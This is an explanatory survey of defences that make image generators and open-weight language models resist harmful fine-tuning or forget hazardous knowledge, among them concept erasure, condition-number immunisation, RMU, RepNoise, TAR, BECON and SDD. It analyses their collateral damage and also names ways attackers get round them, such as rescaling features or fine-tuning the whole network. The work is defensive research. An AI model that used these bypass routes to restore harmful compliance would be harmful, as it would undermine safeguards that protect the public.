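The argument is valid, but it applies only if δ is smaller than α. For a person who appears in one training image in a million, the model would have to match the data to within one part in a million, which real image generators are unlikely to do. The argument also implies very little collateral damage. A model that never produces Tom Cruise must differ from the training data by at least α, but it could differ by exactly α if it dropped his pictures and kept all the others in proportion. Any damage to pictures of other people would have to come from the network's shared weights.

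To block a likeness, Kothandaraman and Pytlarz write two captions for each sensitive image. For a picture from the film *Kung Fu Panda*, the main caption is "a panda doing kung fu", and the forbidden caption describes the character's shorts, small ears and bandaged ankles. Each caption gives a gradient, and the model trains on

g_main − λ (g_main·g_forbidden / ‖g_forbidden‖²) g_forbidden

after rescaling it to the length of g_main. With λ = 1 this is the projection from gradient surgery, but training became unstable at that setting, so they used λ = 0.1, which leaves nine-tenths of the overlap in place before the rescaling. Their proof that the model learns nothing about the forbidden features, to first order, therefore does not cover their experiments.

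The method still had a large effect in the biggest test, which used 2,413 video frames. A score for copied content fell from 0.62 to 0.22, and the match between images and main captions improved slightly. With training on a single image at a time, the copying score fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. These measures cannot show whether the model got worse at drawing people who resemble the blocked person. They also do not establish that the model is unable to learn that person, since an attacker who later fine-tunes it on photographs of them would leave out the projection.

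### What erasure does to similar concepts

Researchers have studied damage to similar concepts more closely for erasure, which removes a concept from a finished image generator. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods, for example by erasing "cat" and then asking for tigers and cheetahs. Accuracy on visually similar objects fell from 85 per cent to between 64 and 83 per cent. When the methods erased one artist, accuracy on artists with a similar style fell further, from 69 per cent to between 23 and 61 per cent.

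UCE spared similar objects best but erased least, and its models still drew the erased object 42 per cent of the time. Receler reduced that to 8 per cent, but accuracy on similar objects fell to 65 per cent. ESD damaged similar objects about as much as Receler did but left the erased object in 25 per cent of images, so more damage did not always mean better erasure.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found larger losses. They tested six methods with 5,056 prompts that combined objects with sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on concepts the models should have kept fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent, with the largest drops for concepts closest to the target. Erasing "blue couch" also stopped the models from drawing a blue chair, but they still drew cars and bicycles after "vehicle" was erased. Erasure removed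 too much in some cases and too little in others, so the networks evidently divide concepts differently from the way people do.

*Beyond Text Prompts*, a 2026 paper on erasure, warns that methods guided by example images may also suppress concepts that are unrelated in meaning to the target but share its shape or pose.

Erasure tests of this kind measure what a model can currently generate, which can differ from what it can learn. In an experiment on sexual images, Abdalla and colleagues found that a model treated with the erasure method ESD soon relearned the explicit content but also learned a harmless concept normally. A model treated with the immunisation method IMMA resisted the explicit content but learned the harmless concept badly. A model that can no longer generate tigers after erasure might therefore recover that ability with a little fine-tuning, whereas damage from immunisation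 could be harder to repair.

When Amara and colleagues used an erasure method to remove cats while preserving tigers and panthers, it damaged those two concepts less, but cats began to reappear. This happened more as they protected more similar animals. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a related problem in fine-tuning: a model that retains the concept "skin" relearns "nudity" more easily. The paper's remedy is to train the model so that harmful fine-tuning also destroys the related harmless concepts. The released model retains the concept of skin and should lose it only if someone fine-tunes the model on nudity. The defence therefore relies on collateral damage, but fine-tuning the model on classical nudes for an art course might trigger that damage too.

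## A linear model that learns one task quickly and another slowly

The experiments on image generators measured collateral damage, but they could not show how much of it a better method would have avoided. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines that question in a model simple enough to analyze with matrix algebra. In this model, a feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer combines the features into an answer. Both parts are linear, meaning that they only multiply by weights and add.

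The developer trains and releases the feature extractor. An attacker keeps it fixed and trains a new last layer on the harmful task, a low-compute form of fine-tuning called linear probing. Other users do the same on a benign task. Since everyone starts from the same features, the developer needs features that make the benign task quick to learn and the harmful task slow.

### Steep and shallow directions

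The Hessian of a loss is the table of its second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the weights move. The squared error of a linear model is shaped like a bowl, and its Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. These curvatures are the Hessian's singular values. The condition number is

κ = largest curvature / smallest curvature

A κ of 1 means a round bowl, and a large κ means a long, narrow valley.

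Suppose the curvatures are 4 and 1, so that κ is 4. Along each direction, a step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by 1 − η × curvature, where η is the learning rate. With η = 1/4, a single step covers the whole distance along the steep direction, but only a quarter of the remaining distance along the shallow one. If η is above 1/2, the steps along the steep direction overshoot by more each time and training fails. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, and at that rate progress along the shallow direction is slow. The general guarantee is

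squared distance from the best weights after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

The upper bound on the squared distance falls to 1 per cent of its starting value after one step of gradient descent if κ is 1, about 16 steps if κ is 4 and about 71 if κ is 16. Nguyen and colleagues point out that learning can be faster than this worst case, so a large condition number is not enough to make a task slow.

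### What counts as immunised

Zheng and colleagues call a feature extractor immunised if it meets three conditions:

- The harmful task's condition number is much larger with the extractor than with the raw inputs.
- The benign task's condition number is no larger with the extractor than with the raw inputs.
- The model can still do the benign task about as well as an ordinary model.

These correspond to resistance, trainability and stability in the 2024 list by Rosati and colleagues. The definition does not include their requirement that a defence also work against harmful data the developer has not seen.

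In a linear model, every invertible extractor meets the third condition exactly, because the last layer can undo whatever the extractor did. The model keeps all its present abilities, so the only possible collateral damage is slower learning. Because the extractor is invertible, an attacker who trains for long enough also gets as good a result on the harmful task as if the developer had done nothing.

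### How the features affect both tasks

Let X be the inputs for a task, with one example in each row, and Y the correct answers. Let θ be the feature extractor and w the last layer. The features are Xθ, and the loss is

‖Xθw − Y‖²

Its gradient with respect to w is 2θᵀXᵀ(Xθw − Y), where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Differentiating again gives 2θᵀXᵀXθ. The factor of 2 has no effect on the condition number, so it can go. With K = XᵀX,

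H = θᵀKθ

K is the data covariance, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The harmful and benign tasks have their own covariances, K_H and K_B, but share θ.

The correct answers Y do not appear in the Hessian H, so two tasks with the same inputs have the same H for every θ, even if one is harmless and the other dangerous. Henderson and colleagues' two tasks, identifying gender and identifying profession, used the same biographies, so no linear extractor could separate them by their condition numbers. However, their network was not linear, and their attacker could change all of its weights.

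Separation is possible when the inputs differ. Suppose that each input has two numbers, and that

K_B = diag(4, 1) and K_H = diag(1, 4)

where diag(a, b) is a matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The benign inputs vary more in the first number and the harmful inputs vary more in the second. Both tasks have a condition number of 4. Now let θ = diag(1, 2), which doubles the second number. Then

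benign Hessian = diag(1 × 4 × 1, 2 × 1 × 2) = diag(4, 4), so κ_B = 1

harmful Hessian = diag(1 × 1 × 1, 2 × 4 × 2) = diag(1, 16), so κ_H = 16

Doubling the second number evens out the benign inputs and makes the harmful ones more uneven. The guarantee improves from about 16 steps to one for the benign task and worsens from about 16 steps to about 71 for the harmful task.

### How far any extractor can separate two tasks

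If the two covariances are identical, so are the two Hessians, and every θ affects both tasks equally. The singular vectors of a covariance are the perpendicular directions along which the inputs spread. Zheng and colleagues concluded more broadly that if both tasks have the same singular vectors in the same order, from widest spread to narrowest, no θ can maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the benign one at the same time. Intuitively, stretching a direction in which both sets of inputs are narrow evens out the spread for both tasks.

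They gave no proof of this, and the claim is too strong if it means no θ can slow one task and speed up the other. For example, K_B = diag(9, 1) and K_H = diag(4, 1) have the same singular vectors in the same order. With θ = diag(1, 6), the Hessians are diag(9, 36) and diag(4, 36), so the benign condition number falls from 9 to 4 and the harmful one rises from 4 to 9.

A short calculation gives the exact limit. Let v be any direction in the weights of the last layer, and let u = θv. The harmful loss has curvature uᵀK_H u along v, and the benign loss has curvature uᵀK_B u. Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest values of

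uᵀK_H u / uᵀK_B u

over all possible u. The largest harmful curvature is then at most r_max times the largest benign curvature, and the smallest harmful curvature is at least r_min times the smallest benign curvature. Dividing one by the other gives

κ_H ≤ (r_max / r_min) × κ_B

The fraction r_max / r_min depends only on the data, so it limits every extractor the developer chooses. In the example with diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), the ratio of harmful to benign spread is 1/4 for the first number and 4 for the second, so the fraction is 16, and θ = diag(1, 2) reaches the limit. The fraction is 2.25 with diag(9, 1) and diag(4, 1), and 1 with identical covariances.

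This fraction measures how separable the two tasks are, so a low value means strong entanglement. It also determines the lowest benign condition number possible for a given harmful one. If the fraction is 16, a harmful condition number of 160 requires a benign condition number of at least 10. The similar spread that Wu and colleagues found to help joint training also makes it harder to slow one task without slowing the other.

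### House prices and handwritten digits

To find a suitable extractor for real data, Zheng and colleagues trained θ to minimise the sum of three terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the benign task. The second is half the gap between the benign task's largest squared curvature and its average, which shrinks as the benign bowl becomes rounder. The third is 1 divided by half the gap between the harmful task's average squared curvature and its smallest, which shrinks as the harmful bowl becomes more uneven. They proved that a small enough step on either curvature term alone moves that task's condition number in the intended direction, down for the benign task and up for the harmful one, but acknowledged that this is not guaranteed when all three terms are combined.

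They scored the result with the relative immunisation ratio:

(κ_H with the extractor / κ_H without it) ÷ (κ_B with the extractor / κ_B without it)

In the two-number example this is (16/4) ÷ (1/4) = 16. A ratio far above 1 counts as success.

Their first dataset described houses by 79 features. The harmful task was to predict the sale price of houses in one type of residential zone, and the benign task was to predict the lot area of houses in other zones. They compared the full method with three others. One used only the term that worsens the harmful task, another was a version of IMMA, and the third minimised the difference between the two condition numbers directly.

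| Method | Harmful condition number multiplied by | Benign condition number multiplied by | Relative immunisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening the harmful task only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Minimising the difference directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

Targeting only the harmful task harmed the benign one nearly as much. The full method avoided this, so the damage was not inevitable with this data. But it worsened the harmful task's condition number by a factor of only 19, instead of 90.

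The ratio can be high even when the harmful task is hardly any slower to learn. Minimising the difference directly gave a ratio of 92.6, but almost all of that came from making the benign task easier, and the harmful condition number rose by only 50%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained last layers and measured how quickly the weights approached their best values, choosing the best step size at every step so that a poorly chosen learning rate would not distort the comparison. The full method slowed learning on the harmful task and sped it up on the benign task, compared with using the raw inputs. IMMA and the harmful-only method slowed both.

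Because the Hessian doesn't depend on the correct answers, the full method must have separated the two groups of houses rather than the two prediction tasks. With the same extractor, predicting sale prices in the other zones would have the same low condition number as predicting lot areas there. Somebody who wanted to keep the model from learning about prices would have blocked it from learning them from only one of the two groups.

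The second dataset, MNIST, contains small images of handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues made a recognition task for each of the ten digits and tried all 90 pairings of one harmful task with one benign task. On average, the full method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 6.3 and the benign task's by 0.15. It succeeded in all 90 pairings, while minimising the difference directly succeeded in 58, IMMA in one, and the harmful-only method in none.

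### Two image-recognition networks

A deep network is not linear, so an extractor that hinders the harmful task can also destroy information that the benign task needs. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and ViT, a larger transformer. Both had already learned the benign task, which was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Immunisation changed only the last part of each network. The harmful task was either to identify 196 models of car, using the Stanford Cars dataset, or to identify which of 211 countries an image came from. The condition numbers for each immunised network are relative to the same network before immunisation.

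| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number multiplied by | Benign condition number multiplied by | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.24% | 62.36% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.24% | 65.01% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.78% | 82.79% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.78% | 83.17% |

ResNet18 lost almost 6 percentage points of accuracy when cars were the target. Further training of the network, rather than immunisation, may have caused most of this loss, because the three comparison methods also reduced accuracy, to between 63.6 and 63.8 per cent, even though two of them hardly separated the tasks. The full method lowered accuracy by only another 1 to 1.5 points. With countries as the target, it lowered accuracy by about 2 points more than IMMA or minimising the difference directly.

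ViT became more accurate after immunisation, but it also improved under almost every comparison method, so the gain is not a benefit of immunisation. Its better results are weak evidence that larger models suffer less collateral damage, because the two networks differ in design as well as size.

The condition numbers for these networks are also rough. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues calculated them from groups of 100 images and averaged the results. ResNet18 produces 512 features and ViT 768, but 100 images can show the curvature in at most 100 directions. Their linear probing test on the car dataset provides more direct evidence. Last layers learned more slowly from the immunised networks than from those of any comparison method. Zheng and colleagues did not report a matching test of how quickly a last layer learns something harmless from the same networks.

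### Tasks that nobody protected

In all of these experiments, the benign task was the one the method protected during training, and the definition of immunisation also covers only that task. A developer who blocks pathogen biology can't list every harmless subject someone might later want to teach the model, so the tasks left off the list matter too.

We can extend the two-number example to such tasks by keeping θ = diag(1, 2) and adding one task whose inputs closely resemble the harmful ones and another whose inputs spread equally in both directions.

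| Task | Covariance | Condition number before | Condition number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign task, protected | diag(4, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful task | diag(1, 4) | 4 | 16 |
| Adjacent task, unprotected | diag(1, 3) | 3 | 12 |
| Task with equal spread, unprotected | diag(1, 1) | 1 | 4 |

The condition numbers of both unprotected tasks are four times as large as before, the same increase as for the harmful task. The relative immunisation ratio is still 16, because it does not include the unprotected tasks.

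Adding the adjacent task to the training objective would not have helped as long as the harmful condition number stayed at 16. The ratio of harmful to adjacent spread is 1 for the first number and 4/3 for the second, so the harmful condition number can be at most 4/3 times the adjacent one. The adjacent condition number must therefore be at least 16 ÷ (4/3) = 12. To get it below 12, the developer would have to accept less resistance on the harmful task.

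Zheng and colleagues did not measure an unprotected adjacent task, such as identifying lorry models after blocking the learning of car models. ImageNet accuracy is a poor substitute because only about ten of its 1,000 categories are kinds of car, so complete failure on them would lower overall accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

### Attackers with other methods

The analysis assumes that the attacker trains the last layer by plain gradient descent. An attacker could instead rescale the features so that they spread equally in every direction, which reduces the condition number to 1. For a linear model with squared error, the attacker could also calculate the best last layer without gradient steps. Either calculation is small with a few hundred features.

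The analysis also does not cover an attacker who fine-tunes the feature extractor, which changes θ and therefore the Hessian. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* raises the related objection that protection based on condition numbers may not persist. It proposes shaping the loss so that harmful fine-tuning gets stuck at a poor solution, and judging a defence by what happens during fine-tuning.

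Making the loss steep in the weights of a whole network may also be harder than making it steep in the weights of the last layer alone. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by rewarding a network for high total curvature. The experiment applied the reward to all the weights, to the first layer alone, and to random selections of 10 and 50 per cent of the weights. In each case, a stronger reward increased the network's error, but the curvature never reached the level that simple rescaling of the weights can produce without changing the network's outputs.

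## Hardening a finished language model against fine-tuning

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight language model can change all of its weights, so a defence has to reach further into the network than it does in the linear model. It also has to work on a finished model, whose harmless abilities already depend on many of the weights the developer would change to add the defence.

### Compliance and knowledge

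Most of these defences try to prevent harmful compliance, where the model answers requests a safety-trained model would refuse, rather than block a body of knowledge. A common test uses BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and violent crime. A separate classifier scores how harmful the model's answers are.

An attacker who wants a model to answer questions it refuses may have little to teach it, because the model often already contains the answers, whereas an attacker who wants virology from a model that never learned it has to supply the information. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, found some evidence that harmful fine-tuning relies on existing information. They trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful questions from a model's internal activity, and the classifiers did no better after harmful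 fine-tuning than before. They concluded that the fine-tuning had used information the model already contained.

The neighbouring harmless abilities also differ. Virology is close to the rest of biology, while harmful compliance is close to answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a pharmacist's question about fatal drug interactions. Most of these papers measure retained abilities with MMLU, a set of exam questions that covers some biology but gives very little indication of whether a model still answers questions like the pharmacist's.

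### RMU and the subjects next to its target

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) aims to remove knowledge from a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, along with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous.

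As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into lists of numbers called activations. RMU fine-tunes the model so that these numbers change on target text and stay the same on other text. Let h be the activations at one chosen layer and h₀ the activations of the original model at that layer. The method minimises

‖h(target) − (h₀(target) + c·v)‖² + α‖h(other) − h₀(other)‖²

where v is a direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much the other text matters. In the first version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, v is the difference between the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice at some topic and one that calls it an expert. RMU, the later version, pushes towards a random direction instead. CUT changes the weights of only three layers.

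The table shows accuracy before and after CUT. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but its accuracy fell much more on subjects close to the target. It held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method had removed introductory knowledge it should have kept. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if they all count equally, a 30-point fall in two of them lowers the average by only about 1 point. *Distinguishable Deletion*, a 2026 unlearning paper, still uses average MMLU accuracy to measure retained knowledge on the same benchmark.

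The choice of retained text helps explain the damage. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles, which gave the method little information about which parts of biology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology papers to use as retained text, but CUT worked better with text unlike the target, because similar text tended to restore the knowledge they were removing. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

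CUT also does not stop an open-weight model from relearning the target, as Li and colleagues stated. The losses in virology and computer security therefore come from making the model forget, before any attempt to slow relearning.

### Representation Noising

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, is a defence against harmful compliance that does aim to slow later training. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

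loss on harmless text + α × distance from noise − β × loss on harmful text

The last term makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The middle term pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise, so they carry less information about it. Rosati and colleagues argued that this makes harmful weights harder for an attacker's training to reach. Rosati also co-wrote the 2026 proof that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning. That proof weakens the argument but does not affect the measurements.

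Those measurements used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Across six attacks, the average harmfulness score of the undefended model rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, but it reached 0.26 to 0.77 when RepNoise was used without its noise term.

The model's general abilities hardly declined. MMLU accuracy fell from 46 to 45 per cent, and none of the seven benchmarks fell by more than 2 points. Rosati and colleagues also checked for exaggerated safety, refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, and found no general increase. This check is the closest any of these papers comes to testing the pharmacist's question.

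The defence depended on changes to the network's early layers, and the protection disappeared when Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten fixed. Harmless text also passes through those layers, so the defence could have done more damage to the model's other abilities, but it did little.

### TAR and the price of resistance

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) extended Henderson and colleagues' simulated attacker to a large language model. They tested their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), on knowledge as well as compliance.

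When the target is knowledge, TAR first scrambles the model's activations on target text, much as RMU does. An inner loop then fine-tunes the model on the target for up to 64 steps, and an outer loop adjusts the original weights to keep the model's entropy on target text as high as possible throughout this fine-tuning. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. The outer loop also trains on harmless text and keeps the model's activations on that text close to their earlier values.

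Henderson and colleagues had raised the attacker's loss rather than entropy. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in later steps. The model started out worse at the target but was not much slower to learn it. When they raised entropy instead, the defence eventually held at every simulated step.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, with RMU for comparison, and averaged the results over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks.

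| Target | Retained MMLU: no defence | Retained MMLU: RMU | Retained MMLU: TAR | Target score: no defence | Target score after attacks: RMU | Target score after attacks: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 66.8% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

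TAR resisted fine-tuning far better than RMU but reduced retained accuracy far more. In the biosecurity test, TAR lowered retained accuracy by 12.6 points, about 30 per cent of the model's margin over guessing. The retained score leaves out MMLU subjects related to the target, so all of this damage occurred in less closely related subjects. The score also understates the damage from RMU, whose worst losses were in the kind of subject that the score excludes.

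More than half of the 12.6 points came from the initial scrambling, which on its own lowered retained accuracy to 59.7 per cent. The rest depended on how much weight the outer loop gave to resistance. At a quarter of the final weight, the model kept 62.5 per cent on MMLU and scored 39.9 per cent on biosecurity after attacks. Quadrupling the weight lowered the biosecurity score by 4.7 points and MMLU by 7.8. A developer can choose the weight, but in this range each extra point of resistance lowered retained ability by more than a point.

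Tamirisa and colleagues also applied TAR to harmful compliance, where it was less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for an ordinary safety-trained model. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 6.3 instead of 8.1. Defences against harmful compliance can therefore cause much larger losses than those reported for RepNoise.

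### Why slow learning needs small gradients too

The linear model slowed learning through a large condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Nguyen and colleagues proved a result that brings in the size of the gradient as well. Let G_t be the amount by which the target loss after t steps exceeds its lowest possible value. Suppose that the loss curves upwards in every direction, with curvatures between σ_min and σ_max. For κ above 2 and a learning rate η from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max,

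G_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} G₀ − A × S

where A = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²), and S is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the gradients that the attacker meets during training. A second formula covers smaller learning rates.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the loss that the attacker still has to remove. This bound is high only if κ is large, so that the first term shrinks slowly, and the gradients are small, so that little is subtracted.

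A bowl-shaped loss with two directions shows why. Each case below starts at a loss of 50 and uses a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest curvature.

| Curvatures | Starting point | κ | Length of gradient | Steps to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 1 unit away along the steep direction | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 units away | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 and 1 | 10 units away along the shallow direction | 100 | 10 | 35 |

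In the first case the condition number is large, but the model starts on a steep wall and reaches the bottom in one step. In the second case the gradient is small, but the even curvature allows a much longer step. Learning is slow only in the third case, where the model starts far from the bottom, on the gently sloping floor of a valley with steep sides.

The theorem assumes that the loss is a single smooth bowl and that gradients are exact over all the training data. A language model's loss has a more complicated shape, and an attacker uses small batches. The gradients in S come from the attacker's whole path, but the developer can directly shape the loss only around the weights they release. The theorem is a reason to try small gradients and uneven curvature together, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a real model.

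### How BECON works

BECON is the training method that Nguyen and colleagues built on this theorem. For harmful compliance, it minimises

refusal loss + λ₁ × plateau loss + λ₂ × smallest curvature − λ₃ × largest curvature

The refusal loss trains the model to give safe answers to harmful requests. To compute the plateau loss, the program takes a trial step of length ρ down the gradient of the harmful loss and measures how far that loss falls. For a small step,

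fall in harmful loss ≈ ρ × length of the harmful gradient

so penalising the fall makes the gradient shorter. The method gives extra weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most. A small gradient here does not mean that the model has already learned to comply, because the refusal loss keeps it giving safe answers. It sits on a flat area, or plateau, some way from harmful behaviour.

Calculating the exact curvatures of a model with billions of weights would take too much computation, so BECON splits each batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and calculates a gradient for each. Under a standard approximation, and up to a constant factor, the largest squared gradient length is a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the smallest is an upper bound on the smallest non-zero curvature. BECON widens the gap between these two squared lengths, which takes only two more gradient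 calculations per training step.

This estimate takes little compute but is crude, because four gradients can describe curvature in at most four directions. Nguyen and colleagues checked the estimate against measured curvature in one component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the condition number there rose during training.

BECON's objective for compliance contains no harmless text, which RepNoise and TAR both train on to preserve other abilities. BECON relies only on the refusal examples to keep the model working.

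### What BECON cost

Nguyen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B before and after BECON on four general benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 59.0% | 55.3% |

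BECON barely changed the model's MMLU score but lowered its school science score by nearly 5 points. In the RepNoise paper's experiment on the chat version of the model, RepNoise lowered school science by 2 points and HellaSwag by 1. Nguyen and colleagues did not include the other defences in this comparison, so it is uncertain whether BECON does more damage than they do.

They did compare methods in a different setting, where a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's examples, a fifth of which are harmful. The harmless tasks were judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). One comparison model had only ordinary refusal training. Vaccine trains a model to withstand small disturbances to its activations, and Lisa mixes safety examples into the customer's training. Booster penalises the fall in harmful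 loss after a trial step, so it closely resembles BECON's plateau loss.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths | Harmful answers after the maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 92.7% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 23.9% |
| Vaccine | 91.7% | 82.4% | 11.7% | 23.6% |
| Lisa | 92.5% | 84.5% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Booster | 92.6% | 86.7% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| BECON | 93.2% | 86.8% | 15.4% | 3.7% |

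BECON gave the fewest harmful answers and learned the harmless tasks about as well as Booster. In two other model families, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, it again did slightly worse than Booster at maths and better than refusal training alone.

BECON made maths harder to learn than it was for the untreated model, but easier than it was after ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on maths problems with no harmful examples mixed in, the BECON model solved 16.0 per cent, the untreated model 18.2 per cent and the model with only refusal training 12.2 per cent. Both comparisons are useful because most released chat models have had some kind of safety training.

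The two parts of the method contributed unequally. In the maths test on Llama-2-7B, the curvature terms alone reduced harmful answers from 23.9 to 20.1 per cent, and the plateau loss alone reduced them to 10.4 per cent. Together they reduced them to 3.7 per cent, which is consistent with the theorem. But on Qwen-3-4B, the curvature terms alone did better than the full method in the same test, with 3.1 per cent harmful answers compared with 4.8.

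Nguyen and colleagues also tested open-weight attacks that used only harmful data. Of the five defences they compared, only BECON ranked in the top three for resistance in every test. However, enough further training has overcome defences of this kind, and Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON on the removal of knowledge. They removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B using an existing unlearning method, with and without BECON's extra terms. Both versions then scored about 26 per cent on the biosecurity questions. After the same relearning attack, the ordinary version scored 51 per cent and the BECON version still scored 26. Like Li and colleagues, they used general Wikipedia text to preserve other abilities, but they reported only the biosecurity scores. The experiment is therefore evidence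 that BECON can resist the relearning of knowledge, but it does not show how the unlearning affected the model's knowledge of virology or the rest of biology.

### Defences that let the model collapse

A developer could also let the attacker's training change the model, but arrange for that training to ruin it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, call this a self-degraded defence. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with good answers to unrelated requests. For example, a request for help with bullying a child online might be paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A program compares the meanings of each request and its answer, and picks a new answer if they are too closely related.

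Harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and the model's current answers to harmful requests less likely. In an ordinary safety-trained model, those current answers are refusals, so the attack weakens the model's tendency to refuse. A model trained with SDD gives fluent, informative answers instead, so the attack weakens its ability to produce answers like that. This damages the whole model only if it uses the same weights to answer harmful requests and everything else. SDD therefore depends on this entanglement, which other defences try to work around.

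Chen and colleagues measured general ability in the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA (elementary science) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 33.4% |
| After SDD | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| After SDD and harmless fine-tuning | 49.1% | 35.0% |
| After SDD and harmful fine-tuning | 29.3% | 13.8% |

SDD itself barely reduced general ability, but subsequent harmful fine-tuning brought the SDD model's MMLU score close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In separate attacks with 100 harmful examples, 80 per cent of the original model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with none of the SDD model's. The comparison of general ability does not include the original model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the drop SDD caused.

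TAR had a similar effect, though it wasn't designed to. Where it kept the target score low after an attack, retained accuracy was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this acceptable because they saw preserving the model's other abilities after an attack as the attacker's responsibility. But if harmless training has the same effect, people who fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes would lose those abilities too.

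### Harmless users with data close to the target

All four methods that aim to resist fine-tuning came with some test of harmless training afterwards.

| Method | Target in this test | Harmless training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Compliance | Five tasks that convert between text and structured data | Final scores within 0.01 of the undefended model's |
| TAR | Biosecurity or chemical security | Economics | Economics score rose by 5.0 or 4.2 points |
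| BECON | Compliance | Film reviews, news topics, maths | 0.4 points below, 4.4 above and 2.2 below the untreated model |
| SDD | Compliance | General conversations | MMLU rose by 2.1 points |

These results show that the defended models can still learn in general, but they are weaker evidence that the models learn at a normal pace. The tests of TAR and SDD don't include an undefended model trained on the same data, and the tests of RepNoise and BECON compare scores at the end of training, when a model that started slowly might have caught up.

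None of the harmless material is close to the target. A stricter test would take a model that TAR has protected against biosecurity training and fine-tune it on ordinary microbiology. In the linear model, an unprotected task whose inputs resembled the target's became four times worse conditioned, just as the target did. A language model has more ways to separate microbiology from biosecurity, but the economics result isn't evidence that it does.

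Tamirisa and colleagues warned that harmless users of a TAR model must keep target material out of their data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. This is hard even for specialists. After first releasing their paper, they found that their own supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of target material, and they had to clean it and train new models. A vaccine laboratory could not clean its data this way, because it wants the model to learn virology. Its reports may produce much the same gradients as an attacker's texts, and the weights contain no information about who is training them or why.

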